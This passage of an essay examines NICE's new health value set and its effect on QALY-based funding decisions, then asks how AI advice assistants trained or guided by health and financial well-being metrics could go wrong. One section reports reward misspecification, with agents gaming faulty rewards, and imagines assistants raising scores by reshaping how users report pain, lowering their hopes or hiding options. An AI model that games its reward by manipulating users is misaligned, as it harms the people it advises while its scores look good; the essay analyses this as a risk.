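| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | Higher in 7, lower in 4 | Lower in 7, higher in 4 | 23% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | 11 | 37.5% lower on average | 61.4% higher on average | 20% |

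The direction was the same for every cancer treatment and for every treatment that did not extend life, including those for migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, psoriasis and hair loss. Results in the middle group were mixed, partly because the group was broad. NICE explains that a medicine counted as extending life if the model showed a gain of even one day.

### Higher values, closer together

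Values in the new set are higher on average but less spread out, because lower values generally rose more than higher ones. OHE notes that the spread narrowed especially strongly among mild to moderate states, where most trial patients are.

A hypothetical example shows why the new value set helps some treatments and hurts others. Suppose a patient's health is worth 0.50 without treatment and 0.70 with it under the old set, and 0.66 and 0.785 under the new one. The gain from improving the patient's health for a year they would have lived anyway falls from 0.20 to 0.125 QALYs, or by 37.5%. But the gain from an extra year of life in the treated state rises from 0.70 to 0.785 QALYs, or by about 12%. A drug that does both could gain more or fewer QALYs under the new set, depending on how much of its benefit comes from survival.

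The old model deducted an extra 0.269 for any extreme problem, which helped spread the values out. Biz and colleagues point out that this deduction applied to 211 of the 243 possible states, and that 210 of those 211 had values below 0.5.

The two value sets also rank some pairs of health states in opposite order. Biz and colleagues found many such pairs when they matched each three-level state with its closest five-level equivalent. A treatment that moved a patient between the states in such a pair would count as an improvement under one set and as harm under the other.

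### From QALYs to a funding decision

A change of this size can determine whether a treatment qualifies for funding. NICE says its standard range for appraising medicines is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, after the government decided to raise it. Treatments below the range generally count as good value, and those above it need special justification.

Suppose a migraine drug costs £440 more than existing care and gains 0.02 QALYs, equivalent to about a week in full health. Its cost per QALY is £22,000, which is below the range. If that figure rises by 61.4%, it reaches about £35,500, just above the range, even though the drug's effects and price haven't changed. A cancer drug at £38,000 per QALY that gets the average reduction of 11.1% falls to about £33,800, inside the range.

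The manufacturer of the migraine drug could respond by lowering its price. NICE stresses that most of the treatments in this group had very small QALY gains, so small changes in cost can have a large effect on the cost per QALY. In the example, a price cut of £100 would lower the cost per QALY from £35,500 to about £27,400. That is a minor concession if the drug costs £5,000 and savings elsewhere offset most of that, but a serious one if it costs £500. To get back to £22,000 per QALY, the manufacturer would have to cut the price by £167.

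Biz and colleagues did not report how many recommendations would have changed. They had to publish results without the confidential discounts that companies give the health service, but they found the same general trends when they included the discounts. NICE says its own confidential price data does not suggest a significant negative effect on recommendations or access to treatment.

The drug industry is less confident. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) describes a review of 71 appraisals, conducted by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), which found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions. The ABPI has an interest in the answer, because its members would have to accept lower prices if NICE is right that price cuts will solve the problem. But NICE bases its reassurance on data that outsiders cannot check.

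### NICE's adoption of the new values

NICE confirmed in an interim methods statement on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new values for its medicine appraisals and guidelines. NICE had described the impact study in its plan for the update as "an educational exercise" that would not influence whether to adopt the values.

That position is defensible, because an agency that chose values according to which drugs they favoured would no longer be measuring what the public prefers. NICE argues that the old survey reflects the preferences of a different population from thirty years ago, and that methods for studying preferences have improved since. Independent reviewers also checked the new data and models. These reasons suggest that the new values are better estimates of public preferences, but they don't make a year without migraine less valuable to someone who has it.

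In its April 2026 proposal, NICE acknowledged that the change could disadvantage some people with chronic and disabling conditions. The proposal included several limits on the disruption:

- The new values would apply only to evaluations that begin after NICE updates its manuals.
- NICE would not reopen existing recommendations just because the values had changed.
- NICE would promote "existing flexibilities" in its methods to reduce any harm.

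NICE's methods already let companies use another quality-of-life measure when they can show that the EQ-5D is unsuitable for a condition. This helps if the questionnaire misses something, such as hearing. It is less useful to patients if the EQ-5D describes their condition well but relieving it counts for less under the new values. Lamb says the ABPI wants NICE to monitor the effects closely and add further protections if patients lose access to new medicines.

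NICE also gives extra weight to treatments for severe conditions, multiplying their QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7. The weight depends on how many QALYs patients lose to their illness, so new health values could change which treatments qualify, but NICE reports that only 2 of 57 decisions would have received a lower weight. The effect on those two could be substantial, because losing a weight of 1.2 raises the cost per QALY by a further 20%.

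### Separating the causes

Both UK value sets come from time trade-off interviews with the general public, so the 39 decisions show that results can be unstable within one method and one theory of well-being. They don't directly show what would happen if an agency changed its theory. Even if an auditor finds that an assistant's advice stays the same after a switch from the time trade-off to the standard gamble, the advice might still change when the time trade-off values it already uses are updated.

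Even within that one method, the study cannot show which change mattered most. NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* says people now seem less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, but adds that the questionnaire, interview methods and statistical modelling also changed. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the whole 61.4% as a change in what the British public wants.

The figure is also an average across 11 decisions that the researchers did not choose at random. NICE warns against applying it to every treatment that improves quality of life, because the effect depends on which problems a treatment relieves. OHE expects mental health treatments to benefit from the greater weight on anxiety and depression, which could offset some of the compression.

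An auditor can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Fitting two statistical models to the same interviews shows the effect of modelling. Asking today's public to value the old three-level states with the old task would show how far preferences have changed. To test the effect of the theory of well-being, the auditor can value the same EQ-5D answers by stated preferences and then by mood or life satisfaction, as Dolan did. The two sets of values should come from similar people in the same country and period, or the auditor could mistake differences between the populations for differences between the theories.

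## What an assistant does when it maximises a domain metric

When new health values change a treatment's cost per QALY, a NICE committee discusses the figure before anyone acts on it. An assistant that used the same values could advise a patient directly. The harm a poor metric does therefore depends on whether the developer uses it to evaluate the assistant, train it, or guide its advice to a particular user.

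### Evaluation, training and advice

A developer might evaluate a money assistant by giving two versions to different groups of customers and comparing the groups' scores on the CFPB scale six months later. A poor metric could lead the developer to release the worse version, but the developer would not have trained either version to raise the score. When the developer uses the score as a reward in training, the model is adjusted to give more of the advice that tended to precede high scores. Errors in the metric then affect what every user hears, and users don't see a score they could question. An assistant can also use the metric while giving advice, by calculating a score for each of the user's options and recommending the option that scores highest. In that case, the user can at least ask where the score came from.

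Evaluations of assistants are easy to find, but few use an official domain metric. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to judge replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The raters preferred replies from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, to the forum's most popular ones, especially when they considered long-term benefit. The older GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. But small changes in how the researchers asked for preferences changed the models' ranking, much as the elicitation method changes the value of a health state.

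Coffey, Perera and Diaz (2026) report in *The Data Gap in AI Financial Guidance Tools* that the financial sector has no common benchmarks for AI guidance. They want companies to judge their products by customers' financial health as well as by efficiency. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) combines prompts from 1,000 Americans with a life-cycle model, which simulates how a household earns, spends and saves over many years. This tests how the advice would affect people's finances, regardless of how they feel about them.

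No developer appears to have reported training a deployed assistant directly on QALYs or a financial well-being score. The closest health examples are research systems that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension* compares treatment plans by the QALYs they produce for modelled patients. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment recommendations* describes a system that learned from the records of patients with this stomach infection and was rewarded when treatment worked. Its developers advise against using it for real decisions yet. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trains health chatbots with rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer.

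Banks also seem to track users' behaviour. PYMNTS's *SoFi Launches AI Coach to Personalize Financial Planning* reports that 70% of engaged users in early tests of Coach, an assistant from the US bank SoFi, took "meaningful steps to improve their finances". That figure covers only people who chose to engage, and it can't show how many would have taken the same steps anyway.

The effects of maximising a domain metric are therefore a matter of argument for now, but we can calculate what such an assistant would recommend.

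### An operation with a 6% risk of death

A 60-year-old bus driver has chronic pain. An operation would cure it but carries a 6% risk of death. He can expect to live another 20 years unless the operation kills him. The assistant has three published averages for people in his condition. The time trade-off gives his state a value of 0.90, and the standard gamble gives it 0.95. Surveys suggest that people like him rate their lives at 7.4 out of 10 and would rate them at 7.5 without the pain.

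The operation offers a 94% chance of 20 years in full health, or 0.94 × 20 = 18.8 expected QALYs. The table compares this with leaving the pain untreated, then makes the same comparison using life satisfaction, with death scored as 0.

| Metric | Without the operation | With the operation | Recommendation | Operate if the risk of death is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off | 18.0 QALYs | 18.8 QALYs | Operate | 10% |
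| Standard gamble | 19.0 QALYs | 18.8 QALYs | Don't operate | 5% |
| Life satisfaction | 148 WELLBYs | 141 WELLBYs | Don't operate | 1.3% |

Maximising life satisfaction leads to the most cautious advice because the cure adds only 0.1 points to his rating, while death would remove all 7.4. The advice would reverse if the zero point were above 5.8 or if the operation raised his rating by about half a point. The effect on him may be far from the survey average.

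With the standard gamble, the two options differ by only 0.2 QALYs, or about ten weeks in full health over 20 years. A doctor might call that a tie and ask the patient which risk worries him more. An assistant that maximises the score advises against the operation just as it would if the difference were ten years.

### Two debts

A woman owes $1,000 on a personal loan at 8% a year and $6,000 on a credit card at 24%. The minimum monthly payments are $25 and $130, and she has $400 a month for both. She can put all the money left after the minimum payments towards the smaller debt first or towards the one with the higher interest rate. The table assumes that interest accrues monthly, the minimum payments stay the same, and she borrows nothing more.

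| | Smaller debt first | Dearer debt first |
|---|---|---|
| First debt cleared | Month 4 | Month 20 |
| Total owed after 4 months | $5,895 | $5,875 |
| Both debts cleared | Month 22 | Month 22 |
| Total interest | $1,654 | $1,416 |

Paying the smaller debt first costs her $238 more but might raise her score on the CFPB scale sooner. Suppose she is under 62, fills in the questionnaire herself and starts with 18 points, which convert to a score of 47. After clearing the loan in month 4, she feels less behind with her finances, less controlled by them, less as if she is just getting by, and more as if she is securing her future. If each of the four answers improves by one step, her score rises to 52. If she had paid the more expensive debt first, she would still have two debts in month 4 and might give the same answers as before.

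An assistant trained on scores at four months would learn to recommend paying the smaller debt first, even though she owes $20 more at that point. After two years, both debts would be gone under either plan, so scores from a questionnaire sent then might not differ. The assistant's advice would therefore depend on when the developer sent the questionnaire.

Paying the smaller debt first can still be good advice. Brian Walsh, SoFi's head of advice and planning, told Banking Dive that paying the highest-interest debt first is best mathematically, but that starting with the smallest balance is much more effective for an "overwhelming majority of people" because they see progress sooner. SoFi trained Coach to frame its guidance with this in mind. Walsh did not say that Coach always recommends the smallest debt first, or that SoFi trained it to raise a well-being score.

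He gave no figures for the claim, but the effect on motivation wouldn't have to be large. If the woman gave up at the start and made only the minimum payments, she would need almost 11 years to clear the card, and the two debts would cost her about $11,000 in interest. Starting with the smaller debt therefore reduces expected interest if it keeps one borrower in 40 from giving up. Paying off the loan also cuts the woman's required payments from $155 to $130 a month, which helps if she has a bad month. A borrower who has kept to strict budgets for years gets much less in return for her $238. Her score might rise by the same five points, so the score would not help the assistant tell her apart from someone who needs the encouragement.

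### Wrong weights, wrong scope and wrong concepts

AI researchers studied similar problems before chatbots became common. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained software agents on rewards that differed from the designers' real goals. The agents directed simulated traffic, set COVID restrictions, gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes and played an Atari game. The researchers divided the faulty rewards into three kinds:

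- **Misweighting:** the reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong importance.
- **Ontological misspecification:** the reward uses a different concept to stand for the goal, such as the average speed of cars instead of the time people spend commuting.
- **Wrong scope:** the reward covers only part of the relevant area or period, such as traffic on highways but not on local streets.

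Five of the nine faulty rewards led to worse results on the designers' real goal. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward while doing worse on that goal. In one traffic simulation, larger models kept the average speed high by stopping a car from joining the highway, which left its passengers stuck. These were small agents in simulators, so we can't infer from the results how often a modern assistant would go wrong, but the categories still apply to domain metrics.

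Applying a population average to one person is a case of wrong weights. Suppose half the people in the bus driver's condition would value it at 0.97 and half at 0.83, for an average of 0.90. If an assistant recommends the operation to everyone, they gain an average of 0.8 QALYs each, so the assistant looks successful. But people in the first half lose an average of 0.6 QALYs each by their own values. If 1,000 people follow the advice, about 60 die, including about 30 who should have refused by their own values. If the assistant asked first and recommended surgery only to the second half, the average gain across the whole group would be 1.1 QALYs per person.

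A metric's scope is too narrow when advice does harm outside its domain. The operation might keep the bus driver off work for four months without pay, and he may have nobody else to look after the grandson who lives with him. The QALY totals include neither problem. A money assistant could make the opposite mistake by suggesting an evening job to pay off the credit card sooner, without counting the lost sleep or the physiotherapy sessions the borrower would have to cancel.

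Developers often lack the information to notice such harms. Coffey and colleagues say that budgeting help, crisis support and financial coaching require details of a person's household, but they found no standard way for AI tools to obtain those details, even when the customer consents. They warn that guidance based on incomplete data may be "technically accurate but practically wrong". A developer could add more domains to the score, but would then have to weight them against each other, for example by deciding how many dollars are worth one QALY.

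A metric uses the wrong concept when it treats what people report as the thing the developer wanted to improve. An assistant talks to the people who answer the questionnaire, so it can influence their answers. If a patient has moderate pain and some problems with her usual activities, and an assistant persuades her to think of the pain as stiffness and report no pain, her value under the older UK set rises from 0.760 to 0.883, just as it would if a drug had cured the pain. An assistant could also raise financial scores by sending the questionnaire the day after a debt disappears, or by encouraging people to hope for less, as when the carpenter gave up her plan for a workshop.

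All of this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Training rewards whatever behaviour preceded high scores, and it may be easier to change how people describe their pain than to relieve it. Some of those changes could help them, since a patient who learns to dwell less on her pain may really feel better. But she could give the same answers on a questionnaire as a patient who has only learned to describe the pain differently.

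Personal value sets correct the weights but give the assistant another way to raise the score. It could persuade the bus driver that life with pain is nearly as good as life without it, which would raise the value assigned to every year he spends in pain. It couldn't do this with a national value set, because other people's answers have already fixed the values.

### Choosing a reward in health care

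Medical researchers still face the problem of choosing a reward. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews systems that learn to recommend treatments, send health messages or allocate hospital staff. A system rewarded for short hospital stays may discharge patients too early. One rewarded for getting patients to take their medicine may keep encouraging them to take it even when it isn't helping. Death is a more important outcome, but it is too rare to provide much feedback, so researchers combine several outcomes in one reward. Choosing the weights requires judging how severe each outcome is and when it matters.

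Zhao recommends making tests of different rewards a main part of any study. If a small change leads to very different behaviour, the researchers have found a problem with the reward and shouldn't just pick the version that performs best. The bus driver's case fails this test because moving from 0.90 to 0.95 reverses the advice. Calculating the values to more decimal places would not help, because the two methods involve giving up different things.

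Most of the systems in the review learned from old patient records, and researchers then estimated how well the systems' recommendations would have worked. Zhao warns that a high estimate does not show that a system will improve care, because doctors may ignore it, patients may respond differently, and the records may omit the reasons for past treatments. Similarly, if an assistant earns many QALYs in a simulation, that shows only that it suits the simulation and its health values. A developer would need to follow real users and measure outcomes that were not part of the reward. The review is narrative and does not pool results across studies, so it gives reasons for these precautions but does not estimate how much they help.

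### A mode for long-term well-being

The user's approval of each reply can also be a faulty reward, so Anderson and colleagues propose an optional well-being mode for relationships, habits and hard decisions. To learn how these turn out, providers would send follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation to users who had agreed to receive them.

For studies of whole groups, they suggest established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which measures several dimensions of flourishing, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Researchers would also measure outcomes specific to each decision, such as regret or progress towards a goal. Providers could first use the follow-up answers to evaluate the mode, then use them to train it once researchers had validated those answers. This plan is more cautious than telling an assistant to maximise life satisfaction.

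The proposal describes three ways to train the mode. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being. Suppose a user keeps asking whether someone who has stopped replying is still interested in her. Telling her the person is probably busy would comfort her, but a reply that helped her live with the uncertainty might score higher. Researchers would still have to show that such replies lead to better outcomes.

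An option that takes more resources is to train another model to predict later outcomes from part of a conversation. Its predictions could provide frequent rewards during the assistant's training, but somebody must still define a good outcome. The option that takes the most resources is to compare whole conversations and favour those that led to less regret or greater clarity, which requires waiting for people to report what happened.

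Training on even these outcomes could reward the wrong behaviour. The bus driver can't regret turning down an operation that the assistant never mentioned, so training on regret alone could encourage the assistant to hide options. Anderson and colleagues would guard against this by making truthfulness and support for the user's agency separate goals, and by setting explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. Users would also choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them, and could overrule it.

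One of the four objections they answer is that training on people's preferences is the right default because a well-being objective would make assistants intrusive or moralising. They would keep the default and add the new mode as an option. This meets the objection as long as people know which mode they are using.

Another objection to using long-term outcomes is that they are too noisy to measure and that collecting them threatens privacy. Supporters propose collecting as little data as possible, with consent, and point out that companies already optimise for engagement without checking its long-term effects. Consent and minimal data help with privacy but do not make the measurements more accurate. The people who answer follow-up questions may also differ from those who don't.

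They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users can choose the mode, see why the assistant disagrees and override it. They accept that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want providers to audit those too. The last objection is that better product design would be enough without new training, but they expect a model trained for approval to keep working against the design. Developers could test this by putting the same "coach" interface on models with and without the new training.

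### Following an assistant's advice

A poor objective matters more when people follow an assistant's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

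People were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. The researchers used software to rate the stakes of the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people followed advice with high or very high stakes, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems.

Following the advice brought no lasting advantage in well-being. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and other aspects of well-being into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but this was also true in the hobby group, so the extra improvement may reflect the kind of people who follow advice.

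The trial did not compare advice with having no conversation at all, so it can't show that the advice was useless. It also relied on people's own reports, covered only one conversation and filtered out potentially harmful replies. Money was not among the topics participants could choose.

Because of the early drop in well-being, a developer who rewarded an assistant for users' scores right after each conversation could teach it to change the subject from their problems to their hobbies. And if people follow high-stakes advice about as readily as other advice, developers can't count on them to catch the assistant's mistakes. The woman with two debts could act on bad advice the same evening, whereas a surgeon would still have to discuss the risks with the bus driver before operating.

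### Safeguards and their costs

An assistant can calculate several metrics and tell the user when they give different answers. In the bus driver's case, the operation scores better on all three metrics if the risk of death is below 1.3%, and on none if the risk is above 10%. Between those figures, the assistant could explain that the answer depends on how he weighs pain against the risk of dying, and suggest that he discuss it with his surgeon. Zhao similarly argues that uncertainty should change what a system does, for example by making it gather more information or refer the decision to a person.

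This takes up doctors' time and may frustrate someone who wanted an answer. Agreement between the metrics can also be falsely reassuring, because none of the three counts the bus driver's lost wages directly. The developer chooses which metrics to compare, so leaving one out could keep the assistant from flagging a disagreement.

The assistant can also ask about the user's own trade-offs. It might ask the bus driver what risk he would accept, what the pain stops him from doing and who depends on him. It might ask the borrower whether she has kept to a repayment plan before. Such questions take time. The online survey for personal health values took about eight minutes, and the intake survey in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) took a median of 26 minutes. One financial technology company told Coffey and colleagues that each piece of information people must enter themselves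 makes them less likely to use the product. Another platform starts with people's goals and values, and has never required them to link their bank accounts because that puts many people off.

Personal information also gives an assistant more influence. In the UK trial, giving GPT-4o access to participants' details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Personalised advice also led to slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than unpersonalised advice, so personalisation may be worth having. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people seek relationship advice from AI models over five days. Those with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the others.

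An assistant that knows what someone hopes for can more easily change those hopes. Developers can reduce this risk by recording a user's preferred trade-offs before the assistant makes a recommendation, and by never rewarding the assistant for changing them. However, the assistant may keep relying on the recorded preferences after the user has good reason to revise them, so the user needs an easy way to update them.

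Disclosing the metric is easier. Anderson and colleagues want providers to say what each mode optimises for and to publish how often it agrees with users or challenges them, including any changes after an update. The bus driver's assistant could tell him that its advice uses the general public's average answers to time trade-off questions, and that it would advise against the operation if it used another standard method. He could then ask who gave those answers and whether they fit his life. But some people will ignore the explanation, and others may trust the figure of 18.8 QALYs more because it looks precise. If the developer used the metric in training, a general disclosure also can't show how the metric affected a particular reply.

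Some limits should stay outside the score. Zhao warns against representing firm clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because a big enough gain can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the bus driver has said that he won't have surgery while his grandson lives with him, and the developer subtracts 0.5 QALYs from any option that a patient has refused. Using the time trade-off, the operation still scores higher, by 18.3 QALYs to 18.0. A penalty of 2 QALYs would stop the assistant from recommending this operation, but not an operation that gained 3 QALYs. A rule that removes refused treatments from the comparison would stop the assistant from recommending them however large the gain.

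Firm limits can be wrong too. A ban on recommending any operation with more than a 5% risk of death would protect the bus driver, but it would also apply to someone who valued her condition at 0.40. With the same 6% risk and 20 years to live, she could expect 18.8 QALYs with the operation and only 8 without it. A rule about respecting refusals is easier to defend because the developer doesn't have to decide how bad a patient's pain is. It still has a drawback when the refusal rests on a mistake, such as believing that the risk is 60%. The assistant should therefore be free to correct the figure and ask again, but not to keep asking until the patient agrees.

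## Whether a limited role avoids choosing a theory

Developers might hope to avoid arguments about well-being by giving an assistant a limited job. Their reasoning would go like this:

1. A health or money assistant is responsible for outcomes in only one domain.
2. That domain has an accepted metric for judging outcomes.
3. Using an accepted metric doesn't require a view about what makes a life go well.
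4. A health or money assistant therefore doesn't need a theory of well-being.

The best support for this argument is that human professionals don't need a theory of well-being to do their jobs. An accountant can find a tax deduction without asking whether more money will make the client happy, and a doctor can treat an infection without knowing whether the patient is a hedonist. Health and money are useful for almost any plan, so professionals can help with them and let clients decide what to use them for. It therefore seems unfair to demand a theory from software that does part of the same work.

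But accountants and doctors don't usually maximise a score. When a client asks whether to sell the family business, a good accountant works out the tax and then asks what she wants to do with her time. Laukkonen and colleagues also compare assistants with doctors and lawyers, and point out that people hire these experts for their judgement as well as to carry out instructions. They use the term "scaffolded autonomy" for this arrangement, in which the client still makes the final choice. The comparison therefore supports an assistant that informs a decision, but not one that uses a metric to make it.

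### Weighing outcomes

The argument does work when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. If two loans differ only in their interest rates, a money assistant can recommend the cheaper one. If two drugs work equally well and only one causes nausea, a health assistant can recommend the other. Every plausible theory of well-being would support these recommendations, and many everyday questions are probably like this.

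Other questions require someone to weigh outcomes within the domain, such as pain against mobility. Suppose a strong painkiller would end a patient's moderate pain but leave her too drowsy for some of her usual activities. Under the older UK value set, ending the pain adds 0.123 to her score and the drowsiness subtracts 0.036, so the drug improves her health. Under the Swedish set based on people's valuations of their own health, ending the pain adds 0.035 and the drowsiness subtracts 0.101, so the drug makes her health worse. The assistant's role is the same in both calculations, so the developer can't use it to decide which weights to apply.

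Money assistants face the same problem with security and enjoyment. A woman with $100 a month to spare could add it to her pension or spend it on visiting friends. In the CFPB's lookup table, feeling one step more secure about her future counts the same as feeling one step more able to enjoy life, although nobody has judged that the two matter equally.

A single decision can also affect both health and money. A 70-year-old man can wait two years for a free hip replacement or pay £15,000 for one now, which would use up nearly all his savings. He has moderate pain and some problems with walking and usual activities, which gives his health a value of 0.691 under the older UK value set. If the operation restores him to full health, he gains 0.62 QALYs by having it two years early, at a cost of about £24,300 per QALY. That is below NICE's standard range, so a health assistant might call it good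 value. A money assistant might advise him to wait, because spending the money could lower his total on the CFPB scale from 30 points to 18 and his score from 67 to 50.

Neither metric can settle the matter. NICE's range helps a health service divide a shared budget, but it doesn't show what £15,000 is worth to a man who may need a new boiler or want to help his daughter. The two assistants could each report their own results and let him decide, as a doctor and an accountant would. This is sensible, but it gives up the idea that accepted metrics can determine what to recommend. A developer who wants one assistant to maximise a combined score has to decide how much money the man's pain is worth.

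### Treating preferences as evidence

Developers could accept that someone has to weigh outcomes but try to do so without a theory of well-being. Hausman and McPherson use preferences as evidence of well-being while rejecting the theory that well-being consists in satisfying them. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being.

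Hausman uses platitudes, such as "illness makes people worse off", to identify which choices are good evidence of well-being. But if platitudes already show what is good for people, it is unclear why anyone should ask about preferences. Hersch suggests a charitable answer, which is that platitudes show the kinds of situation in which people choose well. Policy-makers can then trust choices in similar situations that no platitude covers, such as whether to make school uniforms from cotton or polyester. An assistant could likewise notice that a patient chooses sensibly between painkillers and give more weight to her view on surgery.

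Hersch's main objection, that platitudes support several measures at once, matters less if the measures disagree too little to affect decisions. Platitudes can also help identify bad evidence. In one experiment Hersch cites, finding a dime on a copying machine greatly raised people's reported happiness with their lives as a whole, but hardly anyone thinks a dime makes that much difference.

However, some disagreements are large. The economist Richard Easterlin found that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, but that this link is much weaker across countries and over time. Other economists dispute this. If Easterlin is right, a government that measures well-being by income has a much stronger reason to pursue growth than one that measures it by reported happiness.

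The carpenter's case raises the same problem for one person. Her wish to be rid of the pain may be well informed and concern her own life, and her reports of feeling cheerful on most days may be accurate. Platitudes support using both as evidence, but they don't settle which should count for more when she considers a risky operation.

### A lower standard for policy

Hersch (2016) argues in *Measuring Well-Being for Public Policy; Doing without Theory* that an account of well-being can be good enough to justify government action without being good enough for philosophy. He also distinguishes choosing a theory from choosing how to measure what it describes. For example, an analyst who agrees that well-being consists in satisfied preferences would still have to decide whether to use the standard gamble or the time trade-off.

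In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch argues that nobody has produced an account that covers overall well-being, gives useful guidance and avoids relying on a theory. He proposes a compromise in which well-being consists of experiences that the person endorses and that correspond to something real. The experience requirement is meant to satisfy hedonists and others who locate well-being in the mind, the endorsement requirement preference theorists, and the reality requirement objective-list theorists. He compares this to choosing a sport for three friends to watch. One loves ball games, one dislikes physical contact and one prefers team sports, so they settle on volleyball.

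The compromise gives a plausible answer about the woman whose adviser secretly emptied her retirement account. She still enjoys and endorses feeling secure, but the feeling doesn't count towards her well-being because the security isn't real. Life insurance is a harder case because a father who buys it to provide for his children after he dies will never experience the payout. On Hersch's account, the insurance can benefit him only through his peace of mind while he is alive. A defender can reasonably say that the payout benefits the children instead, but a money assistant that scored the insurance only by the father's well-being would leave out his main reason for buying it.

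The three requirements also determine what counts but not how much it counts, so they can't be used to compare an hour free of pain with an hour spent playing with a grandchild. The case for compromise is weaker in private advice. Citizens who disagree about the good life have to share one health policy, but a convinced hedonist asking about her own savings has no need to compromise with objective-list theorists.

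### Deferring to people's own values

Haybron and Tiberius (2012), in *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*, argue that governments should not assume any theory of well-being and should instead promote what the people affected see as good for them, such as pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle. They call this position pragmatic subjectivism, and published a shorter defence of it in 2015. They want policy to follow people's "personal welfare values", meaning values about their own well-being, which are more robust than mere preferences. For example, a man who would prefer to skip physiotherapy this morning may still value being able to walk.

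Hersch replies that this method adds nothing where the theories agree, as they do on the importance of health and freedom from suffering, because any of them would give the same advice. Where the theories disagree, people's values might be mistaken, and checking them requires a standard that Hersch thinks would have to come from a theory. He also objects that Haybron and Tiberius leave open how to separate values about one's own well-being from other values.

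Their best defence is that much of the argument rests on respect. Officials can owe people deference even when their values are mistaken, just as a bank must let a customer withdraw money she is going to waste. This answers the worry about reliability, but only by giving up any guarantee that the policy makes people's lives go better.

A private adviser has less need than a researcher to separate a person's values about himself from his values about others. The bus driver may want to stay alive for his grandson. A researcher measuring his well-being has to decide whether that wish concerns his own life or the boy's, but an assistant helping him decide about surgery can take it into account either way.

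### Separate constructs for separate contexts

In a 2017 book, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova questions whether people usually need a general account of well-being. According to Hersch, she thinks the meaning of a claim about well-being depends on the context, and researchers can adapt general theories to particular kinds of people in particular circumstances. Hersch mentions existing measures for people with osteoporosis and spinal fractures, and others for children bullied by classmates. Scoring both groups on the same questionnaire would be odd.

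Alexandrova's view is the best philosophical support for the avoidance argument. An assistant for people with osteoporosis could use a measure built for them without taking a position on well-being in general. Its developer would still rely on theory to decide what belongs in the measure, but the theory would only have to fit those patients.

Hersch accepts that most decisions don't require a general account, but he objects that somebody has to divide resources between areas. A health minister may need to think only about health, but a prime minister who cares about well-being has to compare health with education and defence. The man with the bad hip faces the same task when he compares two years of pain with his savings. He can do it without a general theory, as people do all the time. But if an assistant makes the comparison for him, its developer can't defend the advice by saying the assistant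 deals only with health.

### Public justification and Hausman's metric

Some liberal philosophers hold that public officials must choose policies that every citizen has sufficient reason to endorse. MacKay applies this public justification requirement to health metrics. A policy can meet the requirement even if some citizens object, as long as their other commitments give them sufficient reason to accept the policy.

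MacKay argues that experience-based metrics fail because they assume hedonism, which people can reasonably reject. Preference-based metrics fail if they are justified by the claim that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. People can reasonably reject that claim too, partly because we can benefit from things we never wanted, such as a bluegrass band we happen to hear in a park.

He thinks governments can still value health. If officials can't find a method based on values that everyone has reason to accept, they can fall back on a fair procedure, such as a survey of preferences, because citizens have reason to accept that the state needs some method.

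Hausman's 2015 proposal, which values health by limits on activity and by suffering, may be such a method. The grades of limitation run from least to most severe:

1. No limits.
2. Minor limits on social life or work.
3. Major limits on social life or work.
4. Physical limits on tasks such as shopping, laundry and managing money.
5. Physical limits on basic activities such as dressing and bathing, or cognitive limits on the tasks in grade 4.
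6. Cognitive limits on basic activities.

Suffering has four grades, from little or none to severe. It includes pain and distress that are part of a condition, but not distress about having it. Panic attacks would count for a patient with an anxiety disorder, but the carpenter's grief over losing her trade would not.

MacKay thinks every citizen has reason to care about both parts of the metric. People know they may be wrong about how to live, so they have reason to want a wide range of activities open to them, including some that don't appeal to them now. Pain is bad on several views. Some philosophers think it is bad in itself, some think it is bad because people dislike it, and others think it is bad because it is intrusive and disrupts what people are trying to do.

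The grades don't provide numbers, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether severe pain with no limits on activity is worse than major limits with no pain. Hausman suggests that groups such as citizens' juries could reason about these values together. He illustrates the task with the median earnings and reported feelings of people with each limitation. MacKay objects that earnings reflect what people prefer to pay for, and that using reported feelings brings hedonism back. He also doubts that jurors could compare pain with limits on activity without relying on their own ideas of a good life.

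MacKay therefore suggests surveying the public's preferences about Hausman's combinations of limitation and suffering, provided that more of either always lowers a combination's value. Theories of well-being would then influence the numbers through people's answers. MacKay accepts this because citizens would still have reason to endorse the two underlying values, even if they disagreed about the weights.

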